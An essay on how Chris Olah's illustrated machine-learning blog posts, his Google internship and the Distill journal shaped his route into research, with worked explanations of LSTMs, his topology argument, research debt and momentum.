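# Chris Olah's illustrated machine-learning blog posts as a route into research

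## How Chris Olah became a researcher, and when the blog posts came

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine-learning researcher and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He was among the first people to work on interpretability, his main field, which studies what trained neural networks compute internally. He has no degree. Many researchers first came across him through his personal site, colah.github.io, where he began publishing long, carefully illustrated explanations of neural networks in April 2014. The best known, *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), explains a kind of network that processes sequences such as sentences. In March 2017, Olah (2017) wrote that people had read the blog's articles more than two million times, and announced that he would stop writing deep learning articles there and co-edit Distill, a new online journal, instead.

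People have since cited his career as an argument for blogging. In November 2026, soon after Anthropic's shares were listed on the Nasdaq, a viral post on X said that Olah had managed all this with no degree and one excellent blog. Jay (2026) retold the story for the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体* (roughly, "$20 billion: the most expensive AI blog in history"). In this version, the posts spread through the top AI labs, and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, then personally recruited Olah. Dean reposted the viral message and congratulated his former intern.

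The claim concerns career capital, which is what careers advisers call the skills, reputation, contacts and credentials that improve a person's later options for work. Dates settle part of it, because a post can't have given Olah anything he had before it appeared. Most of the posts are dated, and in the acknowledgements Olah recorded whom he knew and where he was working when he wrote them.

### Fellowship, mentor and cold emails

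Olah left the University of Toronto after his first year to support an acquaintance who was on trial, and in 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship. The investor Peter Thiel set up the programme, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to spend two years on their own projects instead of at university. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, Olah said the money was the less valuable half of the award, because the adults in his life, who had not supported his plans, "totally came around" once an outside body had backed him. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the fellowship had served as a substitute for a university credential. Olah partly agreed, and added that it also reassures people who worry about someone taking an odd path.

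He spent roughly the first year on 3D printers and on free software for designing objects to print. The project lost momentum when his main collaborator dropped out. Around the same time, Olah had dinner with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who told him that the work did not look valuable but was a good way to build skills. The dinner came about through Olah's friend Dario Amodei, then a graduate student and now Anthropic's chief executive. Olah therefore knew one of his future Anthropic co-founders by 2012 or 2013, before any of the neural-network posts.

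Olah moved into machine learning through Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer in Toronto. Nielsen was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar series to practise for it, just after a 2012 result in image recognition had set off the deep learning boom. Olah says that Nielsen treated him "like one of his grad students" for six months or a year, and that he matured a great deal as a researcher in that time. Nielsen also influenced the form of the posts. In the acknowledgements to *Visualizing MNIST* (2014), a post about ways to draw data with hundreds of dimensions, Olah credits him with the idea that interactive visualisations deserved serious thought as a way to understand deep learning.

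After that Olah began writing to laboratories asking to visit. When Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put out a call for doctoral students, Olah spent about a week on one email to him. Bengio considered him, and Olah was offered a place but turned it down. He told 80,000 Hours that several of the most important emails of his career took a week each. He calls 99% of the emails he now receives terrible, so he thinks a newcomer can quite easily send the best email a researcher gets that week. He recommends choosing someone whose work is exciting, preferably someone a little less famous, reading that person's papers closely, and asking questions that reflect that reading.

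The emails led to visits, where he gave talks about his research. He describes the results of that research as "very modestly interesting". One talk was at Google. Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years.

### When the internship began

Olah does not date the offer in the interview. The best evidence for the date is *Visualizing MNIST*, which he published on 9 October 2014. In it, he thanks Google's deep learning group for having him as an intern while he wrote the post "and did the work it is based on", and he names Dean as his host. The post contains a series of purpose-built interactive graphics, so he had probably been at Google for at least a few weeks by then. Some biographies start the internship in 2015, which is too late.

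The evidence for the earliest date Olah could have joined Google is weaker. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, posted on 6 April 2014, doesn't mention Google, and Olah thanks Bengio, Nielsen and Amodei, among others, for comments. That suggests he started between April and October 2014. However, the speaker's biography in *Interpretability and Safety*, a 2018 seminar announcement from MIT CSAIL, lists five years at Google Brain, the deep learning group, which would put his arrival in 2013. Olah himself recalled "five-ish" years in the podcast, perhaps six, while Wiblin's introduction has four. The longer figures are hard to reconcile with a fellowship that began in 2012, a year of work on 3D printers and then at least six months with Nielsen. If they were right, though, even the April post would have come too late to help him get into Google.

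If the likelier dating is right, four of the explanatory posts came early enough to have made some difference. The April post is the strongest candidate because it is also research. In it Olah proves that a network with very narrow layers cannot separate certain tangled data sets, however many layers it has. He also tries out a new kind of layer and presents the post as an experiment in doing research openly. A lab deciding whether to invite an unknown 21- or 22-year-old to give a talk could have learned a good deal from it. The other three posts date from July 2014. One is about language, one is about the convolutional networks used for images, and the third is *Understanding Convolutions*, dated 13 July in a copy of the blog's archive list on Hatena, a Japanese bookmarking service. For these to have influenced Dean, the offer would have had to come in the few weeks between their publication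 and the start of the work for the October post.

In his own account, Olah doesn't connect the offer to the blog. When Wiblin asked how he got his foot in the door, he talked about Nielsen, the emails and the talks, and said the field was easier to enter then because it was small and growing fast. He was looking back over seven years and may have left out a post that somebody at Google had read. Still, the contacts he lists came first, with Bengio, Nielsen and Amodei commenting on his drafts before the blog was well known.

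In a sense, the job also produced the posts, because it gave Olah paid time and unusually good readers, which a blogger working alone in the evenings doesn't have. Google Brain had about 30 people at the time, and Olah says he spent much of the internship writing blog posts and trying to visualise what neural networks were doing. His readers at work included Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow, who had just invented a widely used method of generating images. He thanks both in the October post.

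### The LSTM post and DeepDream

The LSTM post, which made the blog famous, came almost a year later, on 27 August 2015. Olah thanks his "colleagues at Google" in it, and Google AI introduced him as a "Google intern" when it shared the post on Google+. The post therefore cannot have won him the internship, but it could have helped turn the internship into a permanent job. Two years from the middle of 2014 would put that full-time job in 2016, when he was about 23 or 24.

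Olah's work on DeepDream is another possible cause of his becoming a researcher, which makes the effect of his blog posts harder to isolate. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) introduced the public to the pictures that soon became known as DeepDream on 18 June 2015, ten weeks before the LSTM post. To make them, a researcher picks a layer of an image-recognition network and repeatedly adjusts the input picture so that the neurons in that layer fire more strongly. This produces hallucinatory scenes full of dogs and slugs. Alexander Mordvintsev discovered the technique. Olah dropped his other projects to join him, and found that it could also show what the network had learned about a single category of object. The images it produced for a barbell, for instance, included the arm holding it. Two weeks after *Inceptionism*, the three released code so that anyone could make such images,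 and *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) remarked on how much interest there had been. Both bylines list Olah as a "Software Engineering Intern".

DeepDream reached people who would never read an explanation of recurrent networks. Olah is lukewarm about what the attention did for him. He told 80,000 Hours that people were excited for a month or two, that much of the response was not very helpful, and that he and his colleagues did not yet understand their results well enough to make use of the attention. But he was talking about his research, and the attention could still have made him better known. Three years after DeepDream, his MIT CSAIL biography described him as "best known for DeepDream, the Distill journal, and his blog". The order of items in a speaker's biography is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that the blog alone made him known. In 2016 he also co-wrote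 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential list of practical research questions in that field.

The table lists the posts alongside his position at the time. His position in July 2014 is uncertain because the exact start date of the internship is unknown.

| Date | Publication | Olah's position |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2014 | *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* | Probably still an independent Thiel Fellow |
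| July 2014 | *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*; *Conv Nets*; *Understanding Convolutions* | Thiel Fellow or new Google intern |
| 9 October 2014 | *Visualizing MNIST* | Google intern |
| 8 December 2014 | *Groups & Group Convolutions* | Google intern |
| 16 January 2015 | *Visualizing Representations* | Google intern |
| 18 June 2015 | *Inceptionism*, on Google's research blog | Google intern |
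| 27 August 2015 | *Understanding LSTM Networks* | Google intern |
| 31 August 2015 | *Calculus on Computational Graphs* | Google intern |

### Shan Carter joins in 2016

As far as the record shows, Olah made his famous blog posts without Shan Carter, with whom he later ran Distill. Carter is a designer who had made interactive graphics at The New York Times before he joined Google Brain. Olah thanks many people in the acknowledgements of the April 2014, October 2014 and LSTM posts, but not Carter. In the LSTM post, he thanks the researcher Kyunghyun Cho for correspondence about "my diagrams". When he gave up the blog in 2017, Olah wrote that his main contribution to the field was that he both understood machine learning and knew how to draw, which suggests that he made the drawings himself.

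Olah and Carter's joint work starts with *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, which they published on Distill's site in 2016, some months before the journal formally launched. In his blog's index, Olah labels the articles that appeared there "On Distill" to separate them from his other work. Y Combinator's *Distill, an Interactive, Visual Journal for Machine Learning Research* introduced the pair in 2017 as the founding editors, with Nielsen on the steering committee. They continued to work together after Google, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists both at OpenAI.

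Olah could both draw and follow the research, and he made the 2014 and 2015 posts himself, with comments from expert friends. The Distill articles had a professional designer on the team. This difference matters to anyone who takes the blog as a model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

By 2018 Olah had firm and unusual views about how to do interpretability research, and he wanted to build a group around them that would share its work publicly as it progressed. He discussed this with his manager and with Dean, and they agreed that Google was probably not the best place for it. That October he moved to OpenAI to start an interpretability team. He left in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues the following year. The fortune in the viral story is his stake in Anthropic. By the time he co-founded it, he had published research for several years and led a team, so it is hard to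 say how much of the invitation he owed to his posts from 2014 and 2015.

In 2026 Olah is partly a public spokesman. In May he spoke at the Vatican when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on artificial intelligence. On his own site he describes his work as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. That was the central aim of Anthropic's interpretability team for years. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

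## How the posts explain, and why one was read by millions

*Understanding LSTM Networks* is Olah's most-read piece of writing. Other people had already published every technical idea in it, and he links to their papers. He contributed the order, the drawings and the examples, so the post is a good place to see how he explains ideas.

### What an LSTM is for

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. In *Understanding LSTM Networks*, Olah first draws the network as a box with a loop. He then makes the drawing much easier to follow by "unrolling" the loop into a row of identical boxes, each of which passes its numbers to the next.

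Olah explains the problem a mechanism solves before he describes the mechanism. To predict the last word of "the clouds are in the sky", a model needs only the few words before it. To predict the last word of "I grew up in France… I speak fluent French", it needs "France", which can be very far back. Recurrent networks can in principle carry information that far, and a person could choose parameters by hand that make one do so on a toy problem, but training rarely finds such parameters. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in the 1990s to address this problem.

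By 2015, LSTMs were behind most of the exciting results in speech recognition, translation and image captioning. Olah ended the post by naming attention as the likely next step. Transformers, which are built around attention, have since displaced LSTMs in most language work, as *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) notes. Recurrence is still in use, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports better results from mixing attention with a simpler kind of recurrent layer than from attention alone.

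### One gate at a time

Olah shows the complete LSTM cell once and tells readers not to worry about the details yet. An LSTM cell contains four learned layers, compared with one in a standard recurrent cell. A short key explains that yellow boxes represent learned layers, pink circles represent simple arithmetic, and each line carries a whole list of numbers.

He then picks out the line that runs straight across the top of the drawing. This is the cell state, C, which he compares to a conveyor belt. Numbers travel along it from step to step with few changes, so something stored early can still be there much later. Gates control the changes. Each gate produces numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies other values by them, so 0 blocks a value and 1 lets it through.

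The walk-through has four pictures. Each shows the same drawing with all but one part greyed out and the equations for that part beside it. Olah uses one example throughout, a language model that might store the gender of the current subject so that it can choose the right pronoun.

The forget gate comes first. It sets how much of each stored number to keep:

fₜ = σ(W_f·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)

Here xₜ is the new input, hₜ₋₁ is the cell's previous output, and the square brackets join the two lists end to end. Training sets the weights W_f and the offset b_f. The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a new subject appears in the sentence, the gate should drop the old subject's gender.

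The second picture covers what to add. The input gate, i, sets how much to write, and a separate layer proposes the candidate values, C̃, which lie between −1 and 1:

iₜ = σ(W_i·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)

C̃ₜ = tanh(W_C·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_C)

In the example, the candidate is the new subject's gender. The third picture puts the pieces together:

Cₜ = fₜ·Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·C̃ₜ

Last comes the output gate, which sets how much of the memory the rest of the network sees at this step:

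oₜ = σ(W_o·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)

hₜ = oₜ·tanh(Cₜ)

Having just read a subject, the model might output whether it is singular or plural, in case a verb comes next.

Suppose one stored number is 2. If the forget gate is at 0.9, the cell keeps 1.8. If the input gate is at 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4, the cell adds −0.2, so the new stored value is 1.6. The tanh of 1.6 is about 0.92, so with the output gate at 0.5 the cell outputs about 0.46 while still holding 1.6 in memory.

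The post leaves out training, so it doesn't fully explain why the cell state, its "conveyor belt", helps. Networks learn by sending an error signal backwards through the steps. In a plain recurrent network, the signal usually shrinks at every step until nothing useful is left. Along the cell state, the signal is only multiplied by the forget gate's value at each step. With the gate at 0.9, about 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps. At 0.99, 37% remains, and at 1 all of it does. Olah refers readers to Hochreiter's and Bengio's papers for this problem, but he overstates the case when he writes that LSTMs "don't have" it.

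Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) showed in *xLSTM*, which Hochreiter co-wrote, that LSTMs also struggle to replace a stored value when a better one comes along, and that they predict rare words poorly. They point out that an LSTM has to process a sequence in order, because each step needs the previous step's output, which makes it hard to train on modern hardware. None of this is in Olah's post. A newcomer in 2015 didn't need most of it, but it mattered to anyone choosing an architecture.

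### What the drawings save the reader

*LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) had described almost the same cell five months earlier, using one detailed schematic, a list of weights and a block of ten equations. The list has 15 symbols because the paper gives the new input and the previous output separate weights and includes "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the cell state directly. Olah needs only eight symbols for the weights because he joins the two inputs into one list, so each layer has one set of weights, and leaves peepholes to a short section on variants near the end. His walk-through introduces at most two equations at a time, with a drawing that shows where their inputs come from.

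Greff and colleagues wrote for researchers who wanted to compare eight variants of the LSTM and needed every part named. After 5,400 experimental runs, they found no variant significantly better than the standard design. Olah cites the comparison, which supports his decision to teach one version and mention the others briefly.

He also ignores the historical order. The original LSTM had no forget gate. Other researchers added it later, but Olah starts with it because it acts first on the old memory.

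*Understanding LSTM* (2019), a more conventional tutorial, is more complete than Olah's post but much harder to read straight through. It does explain why the LSTM design preserves the error signal, but the crucial step relies on Equations 20, 22 and 23, and readers who have forgotten them must stop and look them up to follow it.

Before writing the post, Olah also practised explaining LSTMs in two seminar series he taught on neural networks, and in the acknowledgements he thanks the participants for their patience and feedback. In a seminar, a teacher can see where people get lost, which is hard to find out from a draft.

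### Why experts explain badly

Six years later, Olah told 80,000 Hours why he thought experts often write poor explanations. He had noticed that people who know a subject very well can work hard on an explanation, hear that it is difficult to follow, revise it and make it worse. The new version still seems easy to them.

His explanation is that authors have two things their readers lack. The first is room in working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. An expert already knows the terms, but a newcomer has to hold them in what Olah calls "seven or so slots". When readers complain, the expert adds detail to be thorough, which fills the slots faster. The second is motivation. The author knows why the idea is worth the trouble and got through the hard parts long ago, while the reader has to face them without knowing whether the effort will be worthwhile.

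Most of his remedies are ways to save memory:

- Diagrams let readers see how the parts connect, so they don't have to remember it.
- Notes on an equation, or reminders in the margin, put a definition where the reader needs it.
- A better order keeps an idea close to the ideas it depends on.
- Some technical terms can simply go.

He does not want authors to dumb an idea down, by which he means leaving out the important part. The LSTM post follows most of this advice. It has the drawings, keeps each equation beside its picture, and never uses the specialists' terms "vanishing gradient" and "constant error carousel". The sentences about clouds and France supply the motivation.

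Olah calls the theory a hypothesis and says he is not a psychologist. He also described it long after the post had succeeded, so the post can't count as a test of it. Testing it would mean giving similar readers two versions of one explanation, with and without the drawings, and measuring what they understood. Still, unlike laziness or lack of skill, the theory explains why sincere revision can make an explanation worse.

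Olah thinks all this is only half of a good explanation, the half he can give advice about. The other half is having a clear way to think about the subject. He says he gets "really annoyed" with his own understanding until it feels nice.

### One second, three million times

Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that people had read the LSTM post "several million times". The whole blog had passed two million reads by March 2017, so much of the post's audience probably arrived after he had stopped writing there. His page in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists the post as a "notable work" beside three of his conference papers. Olah says it sometimes makes him a little sad that a tutorial is the most-read thing he has written.

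He uses the number to argue that effort spent on explanations can be an exception to the diminishing returns of most work. Polishing an explanation does get harder as it improves, but once it is clearly better than every alternative, it becomes the one that people recommend and link to. Its readership can then jump from about a thousand to a million, so the same small improvement reaches far more people.

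| Number of readings | Total time saved if each is one second shorter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 3 million | 830 hours |

If a post is read three million times, an author could spend 20 working weeks on saving each reader one second, and readers would still save more time than the author spent. If it is read a thousand times, the same improvement saves about a quarter of an hour in total. An author deciding how much to polish a post therefore has to guess how often it will be read, usually before anyone has read it.

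The sum overstates Olah's contribution in some ways. Some readings may be repeat visits, or people who gave up after the first paragraph. And if Olah had never written the post, most of those readers would have used the next-best explanation, so the post's value depends on how much better it was than that one. For a widely read post, the difference could still add up to a great deal.

The subject also helped. In 2015 LSTMs were the standard tool for many kinds of sequential data, and the many people entering the field needed to understand one confusing diagram. An equally good post on a method that few people used could not have found millions of readers.

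### The topology post

Olah's first post in this style, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (April 2014), had a different purpose. It presented his own ideas about what neural networks do to data. Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending but not cutting or gluing. His proof about narrow networks and tangled data relies mainly on the fact that many neural-network layers can only stretch and bend the data.

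The simplest example uses points on a line. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B has a piece on each side of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Suppose every layer has a single unit, which multiplies its input by a weight, adds an offset and applies tanh. If the weight isn't zero, the layer can squeeze or reverse the line, but it can't change which points lie between which others, so A stays between the two pieces of B through any number of layers. The network classifies by making one cut in the line, and no single cut can separate A from both pieces. If any layer's weight is zero, all the points land in one place and can't be separated either.

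A second unit in the same layer solves the problem. One unit switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2. Both units are off for the left piece of B, only the first is on for A, and both are on for the right piece of B. With large enough weights, tanh gives about −1 for a unit that is off and about 1 for a unit that is on. The three groups therefore sit near (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1) on a plane, where a straight line can separate A from the other two. Olah makes the same argument for a disc inside a ring, which needs three units. He also trained a network with only two, which failed to separate the disc from the ring but still classified 80% of the points correctly.

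The proof is sound for the layers it covers, but Olah acknowledges that it does not cover ReLU, a popular unit that turns every negative number into zero and so can map different points to the same one. He also acknowledges that wider networks could handle his tangled examples easily. The following January, he wrote in *Visualizing Representations* that neural networks are usually not low-dimensional. So the argument would matter for real networks only if real data were too tangled for wide layers to handle, and the earlier post gives no evidence that it is.

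In May 2025, *Hacker News* readers discussed *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on the post, and Olah joined in. He wrote that he had tried hard to understand networks through topology and had found it useful in places, but after a decade "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it". He had found two other ideas much more useful: that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal numbers, and that those concepts connect into circuits that researchers can trace.

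Olah was judging the topological approach by what it had done for his own research, and it may yet do more for someone else. The post was clear enough to inspire a new essay 11 years later, after he had largely moved on. Its clarity helped readers follow the argument and see its assumptions, but not judge whether topology would turn out to be a good way to understand large networks. The LSTM post was safer to trust in this respect, because it described a mechanism that other researchers had already built and tested thousands of times.

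Olah's habit of working on an idea until it feels nice has the same limit. In the topology post, he also tried replacing a network's usual last step with one that labels each example according to its nearest neighbours. He liked this aesthetically and thought it a more reasonable task for a network. Switching to the new step after training on images of handwritten digits cut an error rate of about 1% by a tenth or two of a percentage point. But when he trained networks with the step built in, the version he had found so appealing, they got 4% to 5% of the digits wrong, although he had done little to tune them.

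## Distill, the journal meant to win credit for explanations

In early 2016, a few months after the LSTM post, Olah began to worry that explaining other people's discoveries was not the best work he could do. In the March 2017 announcement on his colah blog, he wrote that his work often "felt illegitimate in some way" and that he kept defending it in his head. Other researchers told him they had similar doubts and felt pressure to focus on other work. He wanted people like them to be able to make a career of explanation without having to rely, as he had, on unofficial support.

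He also had practical reasons to stop writing on his own site. On a personal blog, most of the credit goes to the owner, so it is a poor place to publish joint work. Most of his articles had also taken 50 to 200 hours. He felt that each new one had to be as good as the last, so he could not publish a thought without spending a huge amount of time on it.

### Research debt

Olah and Carter made the general case in *Research Debt* (2017), an essay that Olah mostly wrote and Carter illustrated. They compare a research field to a mountain. Each generation adds stones to the top, so newcomers have a longer climb before they can add their own. Olah and Carter think much of this climb, which researchers tend to treat as a rite of passage, is avoidable. They call the avoidable part research debt, after the technical debt that programmers build up by writing code in a hurry.

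Research debt takes several forms. An important idea may have no good explanation, or nobody may have found the simplest way to think about it. Bad abstractions and notation count too, as Lizka (2022) notes in *Distillation and research debt*. A stream of rushed papers also makes a field noisy and tiring to follow.

Olah and Carter then discuss interpretive labour, the effort of getting an idea across. An author can do most of this work or leave it to the readers. When one person explains something to just one other person, it hardly matters who does the work. But an author writes an explanation once, and every reader has to understand it separately.

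Suppose everyone in a field of N people explains their own work and tries to understand everyone else's. The cost to each person is then roughly

a + bN

where a is the time spent explaining and b is the time needed to understand one colleague. (Strictly, each person has N − 1 colleagues.)

Suppose each researcher in a field spends 40 hours explaining their own work and 2 hours understanding each colleague's. If everyone spent 80 hours explaining instead, the reading time would fall to 1 hour per colleague. Each researcher would spend 40 more hours explaining and save 1 hour per colleague, so the change would save time in a field of more than 41 people.

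| People in the field | Hours each, with 40 spent explaining | Hours each, with 80 spent explaining |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60 | 90 |
| 41 | 120 | 120 |
| 101 | 240 | 180 |
| 201 | 440 | 280 |

The same sum limits how large a field can grow before people stop following each other. If nobody can spare more than 240 hours, the field can have 101 members with the shorter explanations and 161 with the longer ones. Olah and Carter argue that beyond that size, people protect themselves by specialising, and the field fragments. They give no measurements of a or b, so nobody can use the model to work out how far a real field is from the best balance.

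It does help explain why researchers put too little into explanation. In the field of 101 people, a researcher who switches to the longer explanation while nobody else does spends 40 extra hours and saves colleagues 100 hours in total, but gets no time back. Olah and Carter think explaining isn't worth a researcher's time away from new results, because colleagues don't see it as a real research contribution. They doubt that many good researchers make their work obscure on purpose.

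Their remedy is distillation, reworking an idea until it is much easier to understand, often by changing its notation or framing. This can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery. One textbook author can't do it for a whole field, and it requires research-level understanding, so the work falls to researchers, who need a reason to take it on.

### An adapter for academic credit

Distill was supposed to supply that reason. Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal on 20 March 2017, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, and published *Research Debt* in it two days later. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) mistakenly puts the launch in 2018. Distill gives its years of operation as 2016 to 2021, which includes the informal months before the launch. Articles published before the launch included one on neural networks that generate handwriting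 and one on t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data.

Carter and Olah argued that interactive explanations earned no academic credit partly because no journal or conference could publish them. Authors who wanted credit had to write a conventional paper as well, which multiplied the work. The editors later described Distill as an "adapter" between online and traditional publishing. An author would submit an interactive web page, and a university or employer would see a peer-reviewed publication.

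Distill therefore adopted the usual features of a journal, including peer review, an ISSN and permanent identifiers for its articles. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, expected the journal's listing in Google Scholar to help authors get academic credit. Reviewers used a form to score the structure, writing and diagrams from 1 to 5, and also to assess significance and scientific correctness. Much of the process was unusually open. Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where readers could follow the reviews and suggest corrections after publication.

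Distill's editors wanted its articles to have academic respectability and not be seen as blog posts accompanying the real paper, so they could accept only articles that differed substantially from anything an author had formally published elsewhere. An author therefore couldn't just turn a finished conference paper into a Distill article and count both as publications.

The launch also included tools for making interactive articles and a prize for clear work published anywhere. Distill planned to give $10,000 awards every year from 2018, funded by $125,000 from Olah, Dean, DeepMind, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Olah and Open Philanthropy each gave $25,000, and the foundation ran the prize. In *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they hoped a culture of fully understanding machine-learning systems would make harmful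 side effects less likely. They also wanted to meet researchers who could write clearly about how these systems work and might be willing to write about the risks of advanced AI.

The prize's organisers received 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long that they had no good way to judge. They had meant to settle the first prize by the end of February, but had not awarded it by August 2018. The prize page lists no winners.

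### An article that readers can operate

Gabriel Goh's article on momentum is a good example of what the format could do. Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, examines a common way to speed up the training of neural networks. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest. With momentum, each adjustment also carries over part of the previous one:

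zₖ₊₁ = βzₖ + ∇f(wₖ)

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αzₖ₊₁

Here w is the list of parameters, ∇f is the slope of the error, and z is a running memory of past slopes. The step size, α, sets how far to move, and β sets how much of that memory to keep. When β is 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent.

Textbooks often compare momentum to a heavy ball rolling downhill. Goh accepts the comparison but thinks it leaves too much out, so he studies a case he can solve exactly, a smooth bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. In a direction with steepness λ, each step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αλ. A large step size therefore overshoots in the steep directions, while a small one makes little progress in the shallow ones.

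In one of his examples, the steepness ranges from 0.01 to 1. Even with the best step size, each step of gradient descent leaves about 98% of the error in the slowest directions. With momentum and the best α and β, each step leaves about 82% on average in the long run. Cutting the error to a hundredth therefore takes about 230 steps without momentum and about 23 with it.

A conventional paper could contain all these formulas, but the web page also lets readers change α and β and see the effects, including the oscillations that appear when momentum is high. *Why Momentum Really Works* opens with an interactive graphic of this kind, before any mathematics.

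In a progress report in Distill (2018), the editors wrote that Goh discovered gaps in his own thinking while building one of the diagrams. He found that momentum evens out the differences between directions in surprising ways. This is a single case, and the editors had good reason to like it, but it supports their view that making an explanation can be part of doing research.

### Popular, and already overloaded

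By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers and had more than a million unique readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes so few papers can more easily keep its average high.

Outsiders disagreed about whether Distill was a proper journal. Kent Anderson, of the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, argued that if it was serious about being one, it would benefit from an editorial board, a layer of management and other things that publishers provide. The education writer Stephen Downes replied that people already took Distill seriously, and that scholarly publishing needed to change instead. The citations suggest that other researchers did take it seriously. They don't show whether a university would hire or promote someone for a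 Distill article, which is the kind of credit the journal was meant to win.

The editors already described themselves as severely over capacity. Few researchers had the design skills the format needed, so editors helped them, unpaid and on top of their normal jobs. This help could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors also said that some of them found it paralysing to both mentor an author and judge that author's work. They changed the review process, planned to help authors in ways that took less time per article, and began recruiting editors.

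### Why the editors stopped

Those changes were not enough, and on 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. Olah drafted the statement, Distill (2021), with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. In it, the editors wrote of their original idea about academic credit, "we no longer believe this theory of impact".

Distill's editors had come to think that publishing there made little difference to how institutions treated unusual work, because more flexible institutions took good articles seriously whatever their venue or style, and conservative ones remained unmoved. If so, the journal had almost nobody to persuade. Olah's career fits the claim about flexible institutions, since Google employed him while he was publishing on a personal blog.

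The editors reported an impression, though, and gave no figures on hiring or promotion. Many people around Distill worked at companies such as Google and OpenAI, so they knew more about flexible employers than about university committees. Four years is also a short time to change how universities judge research. The editors' experience is good evidence that a new journal does not bring academic credit quickly, but weaker evidence that it never could.

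The editors had also changed their minds about what kept people from producing more Distill-style articles. They now blamed the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skill that an article required, rather than the lack of somewhere to publish. They had seen this firsthand, having spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions, helping with diagrams, writing style and structure. That was about as much work as writing a short article of their own.

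The help also conflicted with running a journal. A mentor is most useful at the start of a project, but a journal editor usually first sees an article after its foundations are set. The editor then champions the author for weeks and may have to reject the result. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship. Accepting would have rewarded the work fairly, but an editor can't independently judge a paper they helped write.

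Articles by the editors caused another conflict. Few people enjoyed this kind of work, and many of those who did were editors, so they wrote a noticeable share of what Distill published. Critics thought the journal promoted the people who ran it, even though other editors decided whether to accept these articles. The editors thought the articles were among the best parts of Distill, but they held back several to avoid looking corrupt.

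Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals and standards nobody could meet. As they tired, reviews became slower and more like an ordinary journal's, and the editors were no longer sure the process was worth an author's time. They considered finding successors but felt protective of what they called Distill's "quirkiness". They also worried that a half-hearted Distill might discourage someone else from starting a better version.

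They still believed that Distill had done a lot of good, but they credited this to its mentoring, sense of community, free template and articles by people involved in it. They thought that being a journal had got in the way.

### What peer review still offers

The editors now expected most authors to be better off self-publishing, which means putting work online without needing a journal or conference to accept it. Self-publishing is fast, allows any format, and doesn't require a paper to fit a journal's subject area.

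They conceded that journal review has several benefits. It can catch errors and results that nobody can reproduce, and can save researchers from reading papers that aren't worth their time. Junior researchers may have no other source of feedback. Review can also make competing groups answer each other's criticism, and it may be fairer if authors and reviewers don't know each other's names.

The editors replied that journals provide these benefits inefficiently. Most papers have a small audience, largely the same people who would review them, so the editors preferred to concentrate review on important or controversial work. Distill had published discussions of disputed papers, and the editors found that reviewers put in far more effort when they thought a review mattered to the field. They also pointed out that many authors already ask colleagues for comments before submitting, and that this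 informal review is often quicker and more useful.

However, informal review only works for authors who know suitable colleagues. Bengio, Nielsen and Amodei read Olah's drafts in 2014. Someone outside the field may have to submit to a journal or conference before any expert reads their work. The editors suspected that journals were not very good at helping junior researchers, but didn't say what should replace them.

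### Where the work went

Distill never resumed. In April 2026, its home page described the journal in the past tense and the hiatus as indefinite. It seems to have no direct successor in machine learning, although parts of the idea survive elsewhere. *new open access journal on visualization and interaction* (2023) welcomed JoVI, which has an optional track for interactive articles but covers visualisation rather than machine learning. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, has a site for blog posts, ICLR Blogposts, where an explanation of momentum recommends Goh's "excellent" article. Some AI safety researchers have gone back to the journal model. *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel and Scope* introduces a new journal for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

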